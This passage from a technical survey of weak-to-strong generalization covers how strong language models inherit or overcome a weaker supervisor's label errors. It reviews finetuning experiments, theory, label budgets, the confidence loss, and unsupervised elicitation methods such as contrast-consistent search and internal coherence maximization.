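They also finetuned whole models on sets of labels that had the same error rate but different patterns of error. Some sets had errors on random examples, others on the longest or shortest prompts, and others on examples where a strong model trained on ground truth was least confident or most confidently correct. Results varied widely. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. With errors on the longest prompts, the models began learning the mistakes much sooner than with labels from a real weak model.

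The most extreme test added the supervisor's judgment to every prompt and asked the model what it thought. The model could now imitate the supervisor by copying a word, and average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, a training method that had reached about 0.8, PGR was only 0.046. A model in ordinary use would have to work out what its supervisor would say, so the experiment gives an upper limit on how easy imitation can be.

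Predictable errors can do more damage than random ones even when they are less blatant than this. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trains a classifier on 2,818 examples to sort questions by topic. It corrupts the labels either at random or by always replacing a topic with the one that models trained on clean labels most often confused it with, so that some questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a finetuned text encoder called Laya and for logistic regression on weighted word counts.

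| Classifier | 20% random | 20% confusable | 40% random | 40% confusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | −3.4 | −7.4 | −8.7 | not tested |
| Word counts | −6.9 | −10.1 | −19.5 | −35.1 |

Even at 40% confusable noise, which concentrates the errors on one wrong answer, the correct topic remains the most common label for each kind of question, so a model with unlimited data would average the errors out. With a few thousand examples, that concentration makes the correct topic much harder to learn.

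### Overfitting during the first pass through the data

Burns and colleagues found that a strong model could overfit to its supervisor's errors before it had seen any example twice, whereas overfitting usually means memorising repeated training examples. When the strong model was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data). The errors carried over to new examples, so the model must have been learning patterns in the mistakes. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout.

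The researchers measured how much early stopping could help by picking the point in training with the best accuracy on correct labels. Compared with the end of training, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and by about 15 on the language tasks. Some of this gain may be luck, because they chose the highest of several noisy test scores. Someone with only weak labels could not use this method. They could stop according to held-out weak labels instead, but that captured only about 5 of the 15 points on the language tasks, probably because a model that learns its supervisor's errors also gets better at predicting new weak labels.

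*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for the rise and fall. In its mathematical model, the supervisor and the strong network both have fixed random features, and the strong network is infinitely wide. The strong network first learns the components of the correct function and later learns the errors caused by the supervisor's limited set of features. Stopping training between these two stages produces the improvement. However, if the correct function has a component that the supervisor cannot represent, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

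### Theories with a fixed representation

Most theories of weak-to-strong generalization treat the features as fixed and study only a linear readout. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) shows which errors such a readout inherits. In its toy case, the correct answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the strong model has y among its features. The weak model's only feature is q = √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is independent noise with the same variance. After training on correct answers, the weak model predicts √0.6·q, or about 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is 0.4y − 0.49z, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

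The strong model then trains on these predictions. The noise z is unrelated to its useful feature, so the best fit is 0.6y and the mean squared error on new examples falls to 0.16. The strong model averages out the noise but learns the weak model's tendency to underestimate. In a yes-or-no task, where only the sign matters, that remaining error would not change any answers.

For n training examples with correct answers **y**, their general result is that weak supervision moves the strong model's predictions away from those it would have made after training on correct answers by a mean square of about

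‖P_s (I − P_w) **y**‖² / n

P_w keeps the patterns that the weak model's main features can express, so I − P_w leaves the patterns they cannot. P_s then keeps the part of this remainder that the strong model can express. The strong model may match every weak label in training by using thousands of minor features that do not carry over to new examples. Researchers call this benign overfitting because fitting the wrong labels does little harm at test time.

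Computing the size of the matrix P_s(I − P_w) requires no labels. Xue and her co-authors used 28 smaller language models to supervise Qwen-7B on SciQ and two other datasets, and found that the matrix's size correlated strongly with Qwen-7B's error, even though finetuning changed all of Qwen's weights. Among the smaller supervisors, the measure predicted the error much better than model size did.

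No such measure can work in every case. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two situations with identical inputs, weak labels and strong models but different correct answers. In one, the strong model's squared error is 1 higher than that of the supervisor it trains on, and in the other it is 3 lower. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish the two situations. In another example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a strong model with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether it can represent the largest part of their mistakes. A few correct labels can be enough to determine which supervisors to trust. With m supervisors, at most m − 1 numbers must be estimated from these labels, regardless of how many dimensions the strong model's activations have. These results apply to linear learners with squared loss, not to finetuning a whole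 network.

Benign overfitting can overcome very poor labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study two linear classifiers on normally distributed features, each fitted to match all of its training labels with the smallest possible weights. The strong model's features include all of the weak model's, so it could copy its supervisor exactly. Its score on a new example is proportional to λx\* + g, where the sign of x\* is the correct label and g is independent noise of the same variance. Its accuracy is therefore

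½ + arctan(λ)/π

which is 53% for λ = 0.1 and 97% for λ = 10. The strong model's features give x\* more variance than the weak model's do. As the number of weak labels grows, the small amount of signal in each one adds up and the rest largely cancels. Wu and Sahai prove that, under suitable conditions, the strong model approaches perfect accuracy while its supervisor approaches 50%.

But more weak labels do not always help. The proof sets an upper limit on their number, and Wu and Sahai expect the strong model to imitate its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features. They also expect, but do not prove, that it will imitate its supervisor when the supervisor's mistaken direction is fairly prominent in the strong model's features. That direction would be a rival feature in the terms used earlier.

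Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that a hidden concept determines how the strong model answers, and that the weak labels have a bias that depends on that concept. Training on these labels leaves an error that adding more labels cannot eliminate.

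The theories that assume fixed features can explain why a strong model outperforms its supervisor, but not why a probe improves after finetuning. If the features stay the same, a probe trained on correct labels must score the same before and after finetuning.

### Theories in which training changes the features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) trains the hidden layer of the strong network. Each example contains noise and two signals, which may be easy or hard. A hard signal can be positive or negative without changing the label, so the weak model, which is linear, cannot use it. The strong network can learn one hidden unit for each sign, much as two units can together compute |x₁ + x₂|.

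The strong network learns the hard signal from examples that contain both signals, which the supervisor can label correctly using the easy one. In the researchers' simulation, 40% of examples had only the easy signal, 30% had both and 30% had only the hard one. The supervisor guessed on the last group and reached 85.1% accuracy overall. About three quarters of its labels were correct on examples with a hard signal, so that signal was on average half as strong as it would be with fully correct labels. The proof needs more overlap, with examples that have both signals far outnumbering those that have only the hard one.

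With 75 weak labels, the strong network memorised them and remained about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000, it also fitted the labels but eventually outperformed the supervisor. With 20,000, it was almost perfectly accurate early in training, when its predictions still differed from the wrong labels, and became less accurate as it learned to fit them. Oh et al. prove the early success; they observe the later decline but do not prove it.

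The pattern was similar but weaker with handwritten digits. The strong network scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. Accuracy varied by one to four points across five runs, so these differences are only suggestive.

Their strong network starts from random weights, so it has to learn the hard signal during training. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closer to elicitation by assuming that the strong model has learned part of the relevant structure in pretraining. The task depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space, and pretraining has taught the model a smaller, s-dimensional subspace that contains it. They prove that training on a weak model's outputs turns a constant fraction of the relevant hidden units towards the right direction, and that the number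 of examples needed grows roughly as s^1.5 and does not depend on d. The theorem thus describes how weak supervision can make a partly learned feature more prominent.

Awano and Suzuki's theorem does not explain how a strong model corrects serious mistakes. Their weak model already has hidden units very close to the right direction, and the theorem does not guarantee that the strong model's will be any closer. The strong model also trains on inputs concentrated in the right subspace and on a transformed version of the weak outputs, which differs from the procedure Burns and colleagues used. Oh and colleagues' theory covers larger errors but not pretraining. No theory yet covers both in a setting close to a real language model.

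### Signs that a model is learning its supervisor's errors

If the supervisor's accuracy is known, its agreement with the strong model on held-out examples can be used to calculate the minimum share of its mistakes that the strong model repeats, even without correct labels for those examples. In a yes-or-no task, the two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, and they cannot both be right more often than the supervisor is. The share of examples on which both are wrong is therefore at least their agreement minus the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the strong model agrees with it 85% of the time, both are wrong on at least 15% of examples, so the strong model repeats at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy after ordinary finetuning.

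Agreement should be measured on examples outside the training set, because a model can fit the weak labels perfectly with either good or bad features. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied networks trained on four clusters like those of Frei and colleagues, again with some flipped labels. After one step, the network fitted every training label but was close to chance on new examples. Later it became nearly as accurate as possible on new examples while still fitting the wrong training labels.

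With a small set of trustworthy labels, one can track during training how often the strong model repeats the supervisor's mistakes. If that rate rises while accuracy on the trustworthy labels falls, training has gone on too long. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, a set of 200 trustworthy labels would include about 60 examples it got wrong, enough to detect a rise in the rate from 40% to 60% but not from 40% to 45%.

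The same labels can be used before finetuning to train a probe that predicts, from the original strong model's activations, which examples the supervisor gets wrong. If the probe does clearly better than chance, the strong model already represents something that could help it learn those errors. A failed probe is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since 60 mistakes are few to learn from. Comparing several supervisors can't replace correct labels because, as Li and Cai point out, their disagreements do not reveal an error they all share.

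It is easier to test for a particular feature that one already suspects. To check for the length rule, one can pad short questions with irrelevant text and see whether the supervisor's answers change. If they do, and the strong model's answers change in the same way after finetuning but did not before, the strong model has learned the rule from the weak labels.

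## Raising salience with prompts, unlabelled text and a few good labels

If a strong model copies its supervisor's errors because they are easier to learn than the truth, making the truth easier to learn may help. Someone with few correct labels can train the model on unlabelled text, put solved examples in the prompt, or add some correct labels to a large number of weak ones. These methods often raise accuracy, but few of the experiments probed the activations, so the idea that they work by raising salience is usually an inference.

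### Training on conversations without their ratings

Burns and colleagues got their worst results when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each item in the dataset contained a conversation, at least two candidate replies and a person's choice between them. Before training the strong model on the weak labels, the researchers tried finetuning it to predict the text of all the conversations and replies, ignoring the choices, a step they call generative finetuning. The idea follows earlier evidence that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently.

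The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, from roughly 10%. When the researchers also used correct labels to decide when to stop training, PGR reached 30% to 40%.

PGR can exaggerate a gain like this because the ceiling model received the same extra step but the supervisor did not. Suppose the supervisor scores 65%, the strong model 66% and the ceiling 75%, so that PGR is 10%. If generative finetuning made the strong model and the ceiling each one point more accurate for some reason unrelated to salience, PGR would rise to (67 − 65) / (76 − 65) = 18%. When Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor the extra step as well, PGR still improved, so this effect probably does not explain the whole gain.

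The training text may also have leaked information. It included replies that people had ranked worst, so it did not show which replies people preferred. But people or more capable models may have written some of the replies, and a model trained to predict them could learn what a good reply looks like. The supervisor of a superhuman model would have no such text. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with replies written only by weaker models.

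They inferred the rise in salience from the PGR. One could measure it by probing the model for people's preferences before and after generative finetuning, using small numbers of labels. Finetuning a second copy on the same amount of unrelated conversation would show whether the text has to be relevant to the task.

### Spending a budget on weak and correct labels

Mallen and Belrose asked how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and weak ones. In their main experiments, a correct label costs 1 unit and a weak label costs 0.1. The weak supervisor is Qwen-1.5 0.5B, finetuned on 8,000 correct labels, and the strong model is Llama-3 8B. The tasks are yes-or-no versions of datasets on science, reading and common sense.

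Their basic method, sequential finetuning, trains the strong model on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. Each stage ends when the model stops improving on held-out labels of the same kind. These held-out labels also count towards the budget.

The best split between weak and correct labels depends on the budget. With a small budget, it is best to buy only weak labels, because the model learns more from ten mediocre labels than from one good one. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. With a larger budget, the model gets close to the limit of what weak labels can provide, and correct labels become worth their higher price. In this mixed regime, it is best to buy many weak labels and a smaller number of correct ones. Once the budget covers enough correct labels to train the model almost fully, weak labels add little, and the regime is quality-dominant.

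The table shows average accuracy on HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA. The numbers of labels bought are calculated from the share of weak labels that worked best at each budget. For example, when 90% of the labels are weak, the average label costs 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 units, so 257 units buy about 1,350 labels.

| Budget | Weak share of labels | What to buy | Sequential finetuning | With two solved examples in each prompt |
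|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 650 weak | 70% | 75% |
| 257 | 90% | about 1,220 weak, 135 correct | 77% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | about 420 weak, 980 correct | 82% | 84% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 4,097 correct | 87% | 88% |

With a budget of 257 units, correct labels make up a tenth of the purchase but about half the cost. At 1,025 units, they account for 96% of the cost. These figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded and the budgets are upper limits. The number of correct labels at 257 units could be between about 90 and 165.

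The weak labels contribute a lot. When the price of a weak label rises to 0.5 units, the best result from sequential finetuning is only 56% with a budget of 65 units and 63% with 257. Those budgets could also have been spent entirely on correct labels, so 65 correct labels cannot have done better than 56%, compared with 70% for 650 weak ones.

The exact split between weak and correct labels seems to matter less at 1,025 units. Two variants of the method reached the same 82% with 90% weak labels, or roughly 4,860 weak and 540 correct. One of these variants, uncertainty sampling, collects correct labels for the questions the model is least sure about after the weak stage. It did slightly better than random selection at 257 units (79% against 77%), but someone has to supply labels halfway through training.

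These figures probably overstate the value of the weak labels. The budget leaves out the 8,000 correct labels that trained the supervisor, which is reasonable if the supervisor stands in for a cheap human labeller. But the weak labels also cover those 8,000 training questions, on which the supervisor is likely to be unusually accurate. Mallen and Belrose also selected the best division at each budget after seeing the test results. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.5 4B, weak labels alone did well enough that mixing helped less.

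Sequential finetuning might work because the weak stage makes the correct answers easier to decode, as in the probing experiment by Burns and colleagues, and the correct labels then teach the model to output those answers. Mallen and Belrose did not probe the model between the stages, but one could test this explanation by training a linear probe on the 135 correct labels instead of finetuning further. If the probe did as well as the further finetuning, the weak stage would already have produced the features the task needs.

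### Solved examples in the prompt

For the table's last column, the procedure adds two solved examples, both with weak labels, before each question during finetuning and testing. The clearest gain is five points, at 65 units. The other gains are zero to two points, and accuracy typically varied by one to three points between random seeds.

The quality of the finetuning labels mattered a lot, but it made little difference whether the two examples in the prompt had weak or correct labels. This suggests that the model mainly uses the examples to identify what kind of judgment it has to make. Even an example with a wrong label shows that the task is to say whether an answer fits a question. The example labels matter more when the prompt is the only supervision. When Burns and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt without finetuning, the models did worse with weak labels than with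 correct ones.

In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, prompting alone was the best choice only for the smallest budgets. It reached 58% with 5 units and stayed there at larger budgets.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues ran a larger study of the combination, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (December 2025). They tested Gemma-2 models on 23 tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022, comparing finetuning alone, solved examples in the prompt alone, and finetuning on prompts that contain solved examples. All the labels were correct.

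| Labelled examples | Model size | Finetuning only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 billion | 52.8% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
| 30 | 27 billion | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| about 150 | 9 billion | 69.7% | 56.6% | 78.7% |
| about 150 | 27 billion | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, the combined method did almost as well as finetuning alone with about 150. Bornschein and colleagues estimate that it needs three to ten times less data to reach the same accuracy. Higher salience may be one reason, but they did not measure salience. Their training also computes a loss on every answer in the prompt, so each step trains the model on several examples, which may account for some of the gain.

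They also avoid setting labels aside for validation. They have the model predict each new example before training on it, and use the average score to choose the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. When the score is log loss, the total is the same kind of sum as the online codelength. This would help someone with a budget of 65 units, since validation labels count towards Mallen and Belrose's budgets.

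### Does a prompt make the task more salient?

Mallen and Belrose suspect that solved examples make the task more salient, but they did not use probes to check. Two other studies looked at how prompts change what a linear classifier can read, though neither involved finetuning the model.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained linear probes on GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, positive film reviews and correct answers to difficult factual questions. In one condition, the model processed a passage without being given a task. In another, the prompt also named the task, for instance by asking whether the passage contained violence, and the probe used the activations at the last token before the reply. Naming the task made the probes more accurate, especially when they had few training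 labels or when the test data differed from the training data. The prompt therefore made the tasks more salient, as measured by how few labels a probe needs.

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) examined prompts that show solved examples rather than just naming the task. With no examples in the prompt, a linear boundary separated the activations for the different correct labels only slightly. The separation became clearer with more examples, but the model's own choice among the label words improved much less. A prompt can therefore make the answer easier to decode from the activations without improving the model's replies to the same degree.

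One could test Mallen and Belrose's explanation directly by recording Llama-3 8B's activations for the same questions under several prompts: no examples, two examples with weak labels, two with correct labels, and two from an unrelated task. The unrelated examples control for the length and format of the prompt. One would then fit probes with 16, 64 and 256 correct labels under each prompt, averaging over many random draws. If the explanation is right, examples from the same task should help most when the probe has few labels, and the tasks that gain most in probing should also gain most in finetuning.

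The probes should cover several tokens and layers, because a prompt that ends where the answer belongs may only move existing information to the last token. It would also be worth training probes to predict the supervisor's mistakes, because a prompt that makes the truth easier to decode could also make those mistakes easier to learn.

### Reinforcing the strong model's own answers

The confidence loss needs no extra text or labels. Burns and colleagues designed it to let the strong model disagree with its supervisor:

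L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the strong model's probability that the answer to question x is "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, the usual training penalty for predictions that differ from a target. f̂(x) is the strong model's current answer treated as certain, so it equals 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises from 0 during the first fifth of training and then stays at 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

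This is the same as training on a blend of the two answers, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the strong model gives it 0.8. At the start of training the target is 0.3, which pushes the model towards "no". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which pushes the model slightly further towards "yes". When α is at least 0.5 and the strong model answers "yes", the target is at least one half, whatever probability the supervisor gives. The supervisor can then change the strong model's answer only through what the model learns from other questions.

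The researchers set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This keeps the model from reinforcing a tendency to give the same answer to everything, but it assumes both answers are equally common.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the confidence loss increased the median PGR across 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The strong models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisor. Smaller strong models did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary finetuning, and on some datasets it helped little or reduced performance.

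Later studies have found smaller and less consistent effects. In 2024 EleutherAI, Mallen and Belrose's research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but neither of two significance tests showed a clear improvement (p = 0.135 for the mean and 0.079 for the median). If each dataset were a fair coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests also account for the size of each difference, so there were probably many small gains and a few larger losses.

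EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly these model sizes. Mallen and Belrose used the same strong model and found that adding the loss to the weak stage either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by a point at every budget from 17 to 4,097 units.

Results from Lang and colleagues, whose strong model is the larger Qwen-14B, depend on the dataset and the supervisor. The table gives the PGR.

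| Supervisor | Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ordinary | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | ordinary | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B | confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |

On BoolQ, ordinary training with GPT-2 as supervisor left the strong model only one point more accurate than GPT-2. Its answers were hardly better than the weak labels, so reinforcing them with the confidence loss could do little to improve accuracy. With the better supervisor, the strong model reached 81% after ordinary training, and the confidence loss helped. This explanation doesn't fit CosmosQA, where the loss helped only with the worse supervisor.

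Two other papers give reasons for caution. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports slight improvements for models of the GPT-2 series with α set to 0.2. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) studies whether strong models acquire trustworthiness properties from weak ones, and finds that results tended to get worse as α increased from 0 to 1. The strong model is supposed to learn these properties from its supervisor, so training it towards its own answers may be counterproductive here.

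The confidence loss can only strengthen an answer the strong model already leans towards. Burns and colleagues take its success as a sign that the correct answer is often salient, but the loss would also strengthen a salient wrong answer. One could test their interpretation by comparing the gain from the loss on each dataset with the learning curve of a probe on the original model.

### Choosing which labels to trust

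Another approach uses the strong model's predictions to decide when to rely on its supervisor. Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, using correct labels from a different dataset. During weak training, they used the model's own answers where it predicted that it would be right. Elsewhere they used the supervisor's labels, adjusted towards the labels of questions with similar final-layer activations. PGR on SciQ rose from 46% to 65% with GPT-2 as supervisor, and from 45% to 71% with Qwen-1.8B. The method also improved on ordinary finetuning in all four tests on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It requires correct labels for another dataset, but these may be much easier to get than labels for the task one cares about.

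Frozen activations can also help to select labels. EleutherAI trained simple probes on the weak labels and dropped the 10% of examples on which the probe and the supervisor disagreed most, but this did worse than keeping all the data. In 2026, one of the AI agents that Wen and colleagues used to research weak supervision found a more successful version for Qwen3-4B. It favoured weak labels that a probe could predict from the model's activations and that similar examples shared, applied two other criteria, and trained on the best-scoring half. PGR on predicting people's preferences reached 0.75. The method measures a kind of salience, that of the supervisor's label, so a mistake that the strong model can easily predict would also meet the predictability criterion.

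A simpler method reached 0.68. The agent first trained the model on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Training only on confident labels was one of the hand-tuned methods that had reached at most 0.23.

The agents could submit predictions without limit and see the resulting PGR, so the correct test labels helped them choose a method. A person without those labels would lack this advantage. One of the agents' best ideas also combined weak labels with the untrained strong model's own preferences, and reached a PGR of 0.78. It brought no significant gain on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's preferences being too faint when it had to choose between two replies with a single token, and suspect that a better way of asking would have brought out more.

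### Larger models seem to need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose compared three strong models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably elicited Llama-3 8B's latent knowledge, but the same numbers elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's finetuning service accepts. Weak labels were therefore never worth buying for GPT-4o mini, even though they cost a tenth as much as correct ones.

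Size is only one possible reason. The Llama models had to learn a new output layer from random weights, while GPT-4o mini used the difference between its existing scores for "Yes" and "No". OpenAI had also trained it after pretraining, possibly in ways that make answers to exam questions especially easy to elicit. The comparison between the two Llama models is cleaner, but it covers only one dataset. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence weak.

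In the experiments by Bornschein and colleagues, going from 30 to about 150 examples raised the accuracy of finetuning alone by 17 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and by 10 points for the 27-billion-parameter model, so with 30 examples the larger model was already closer to the accuracy it reached with 150. With solved examples in the prompt, the same increase raised the accuracy of both models by about 10 points. The larger model's advantage of needing fewer labels largely disappeared, perhaps because the prompt gave the smaller model information about the task that it would otherwise have had to learn from more labels.

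*Bits That Count* reports a low count of bits, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a low count of trained parameters. Both results held across model sizes, and the parameter result extends to reasoning models. Neither result shows that the number of labels needed keeps falling as models grow. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that its method matched human supervision on some tasks without any correct labels, but the method failed on the poems about the sun.

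## Checking whether another feature is more salient than the truth

Unsupervised elicitation methods search for a labelling that has some property of truth, such as consistency. They can do nearly as well as supervised training when truth is the most salient feature with that property. If another such feature is more salient, they tend to find that one instead, and their own scores don't reveal the mistake. Finetuning on weak labels carries a similar risk.

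### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) on this fact. They turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and subtract the average activation for each ending to remove the effect of the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average of

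L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". The researchers reported the better of the two readings, but a few correct labels would usually be enough to choose between them.

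Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and logistic regression on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also held up when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS scored 83.8% with the wrong answers and 82.1% without them. (Correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format may have done the damage.)

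An even simpler method finds the first principal component of the differences between the two activations in each pair, which is the direction along which these differences vary most. It averaged 70.1%, so on these datasets truth was often the most salient difference between the two texts in a pair, when salience is measured by variance.

### Why other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not special in this respect. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

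[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the best possible score. The theorem does not show that a linear probe can compute h from real activations, or that training would find such a probe. That depends on which features the model represents and how prominently.

Experiments with film reviews show how a probe can find another feature instead of the truth. Each contrast pair consists of two texts, one ending by calling the review "positive" and the other "negative". Let l be +1 for the text that ends in "positive" and −1 for the other, and let t be +1 if the review really is positive and −1 if not. The text is true when t·l = 1. Suppose both texts also include Alice's opinion of the review, a, which is +1 if she calls it positive and −1 if negative, and the model represents whether the last word agrees with her, a·l. From the "negative" text to the "positive" one, the truth signal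 changes from −t to t and the agreement signal from −a to a. Both reverse sign, as the consistency term requires, so the probe tends to find whichever signal is stronger.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, make the link to variance explicit. Let X and Y be the positions of the two texts along some direction, after subtracting the averages. Then

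Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The squared terms are large when both texts lie far from zero, which allows confident answers. The last term adds to the variance when the texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which makes the answers consistent. CCS therefore favours roughly the same directions as the principal component method, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods made similar predictions.

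In the experiment with Alice, the prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies and assigned her a random opinion of each review. Unsupervised probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla predicted her opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. Adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text reduced the unsupervised probes' accuracy on sentiment to chance, and many CCS runs produced probes that identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the sentiment was still linearly decodable.

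Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have found a feature for whether the two instances of "positive" or "negative" match, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs, since either would explain the result equally well. Another experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question. Alice classified example texts by topic but always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, gave the answer she would have given. The principal component method still mostly gave the right answer.

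Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models, including Mistral-7B, and think model size is the most likely reason. If they are right, more capable models may represent a character's implied views more prominently, which would make these methods less reliable where they are most needed. The comparison includes too few models to establish a trend.

The wording of the prompt can also change how salient truth is without changing how well a linear probe can decode it. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on true and false claims, many of them based on common misconceptions. Adding an instruction to interpret each claim literally and research it carefully raised the accuracy of the principal component method from 66% to 79% and of CCS from 66% to 73%. A probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with or without the instruction. Someone without correct labels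 would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency tests to exclude features like the presence of the word "Banana", but not the beliefs of other people. A language model can predict text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, had suggested that there would be few such features, so one could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, but even a long list might be manageable with some correct labels. Ideally, choosing among 1,000 candidates takes only about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), provided the candidates disagree on the labelled questions.

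### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the source of the poems about the sun, searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labelled examples D with the highest score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

P is the pretrained model's probability for label yᵢ when the prompt contains the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true", and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), giving every example the same label could score well.

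The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise U and occasionally keeps one that lowers U, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then finetune the model on the resulting labels. The table compares test accuracy for Llama 3.1 models.

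| Task | ICM | Human-provided labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

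Humans scored only 60% on the gender task, so ICM brought out an ability that people could not have supervised well. The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also compares ICM's labels with correct labels that were randomly corrupted to match ICM's accuracy. ICM's labels worked better in prompts, even though predictable errors usually do more harm than random ones. ICM's errors fit the model's own concept of the task, so they may do little to obscure what the task is.

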